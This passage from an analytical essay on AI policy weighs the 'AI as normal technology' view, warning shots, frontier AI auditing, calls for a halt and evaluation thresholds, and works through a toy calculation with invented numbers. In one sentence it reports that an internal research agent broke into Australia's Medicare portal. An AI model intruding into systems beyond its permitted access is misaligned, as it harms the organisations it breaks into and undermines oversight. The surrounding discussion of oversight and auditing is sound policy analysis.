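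The METR estimate does not by itself refute this, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said that models would improve slowly. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, while slow adoption has more to do with messy work in real organisations. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor objected when people moved towards their view only because one new model, GPT-5, was disappointing. By the same standard, one striking estimate is not enough reason to abandon their view.

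Two developments since they wrote are harder to reconcile with their view. First, AI companies have adopted their own products very quickly, and METR thinks this adoption explains most of the speed-up at Anthropic. Slow change in hospitals and law firms gives no protection if the most important users are the developers. Second, the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal research system, which suggests that a dangerous system may not have to spread through the economy before it does harm.

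*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects to a different step in the argument. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Gradual change can still lead to a new kind of outcome, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The essay does accept that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may be right, for other reasons. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the most urgent disputes over AI policy are fundamentally about how normal AI is. That seems right about timing, since only people who expect AI to cause ordinary problems can be comfortable with the usual delays.

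### Prepare, act now or keep options open?

People who expect a warning shot mostly advise preparing for it by having draft laws and expert bodies in place. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of independent auditors with access to companies' confidential information. Of their four levels of audit, the lowest matches the best current practice, and the second would examine the whole organisation and rely less on the company's own statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Creating such a profession would take years, which is a good reason to start before a disaster.

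Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI now. They agree that people should prepare to use a warning shot, but think it reckless to rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to keep options open through measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better computer security and research on AI's actual effects. They fear that drastic restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies or governments.

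A simple calculation shows where these views diverge. Let c be the yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe and e the yearly chance of a reform that prevents one. If both stay constant and never happen in the same year, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

c / (c + e)

Suppose c is 2%, the chance of a warning shot each year is 10%, and half of all warning shots lead to adequate reform, so e is 5%. These numbers are invented, like the strategies in the table.

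| Strategy | Yearly chance of adequate reform | Chance that catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a warning shot | 5% | 29% |
| Prepare, so that 90% of warning shots work | 9% | 18% |
| Campaign now, adding a 5% yearly chance of reform without a warning | 10% | 17% |
| Do both | 14% | 13% |

Preparing and campaigning help about equally in this example, and doing both helps more than doing either alone. But if the yearly chance of catastrophe, c, were only 0.1%, waiting would leave a 2% chance that the catastrophe came first. The harms of a halt, such as delayed medicines, would then be much harder to justify. People who agree completely about the history of reform can therefore still give opposite advice because they disagree about c, and past disasters provide little evidence about it.

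One compromise is to decide in advance which evidence should trigger stricter rules, instead of waiting for a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, how many major business decisions AI systems make. AI companies already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they mostly judge for themselves whether their models have reached them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such thresholds are more useful if someone outside the company can decide when they have been crossed.
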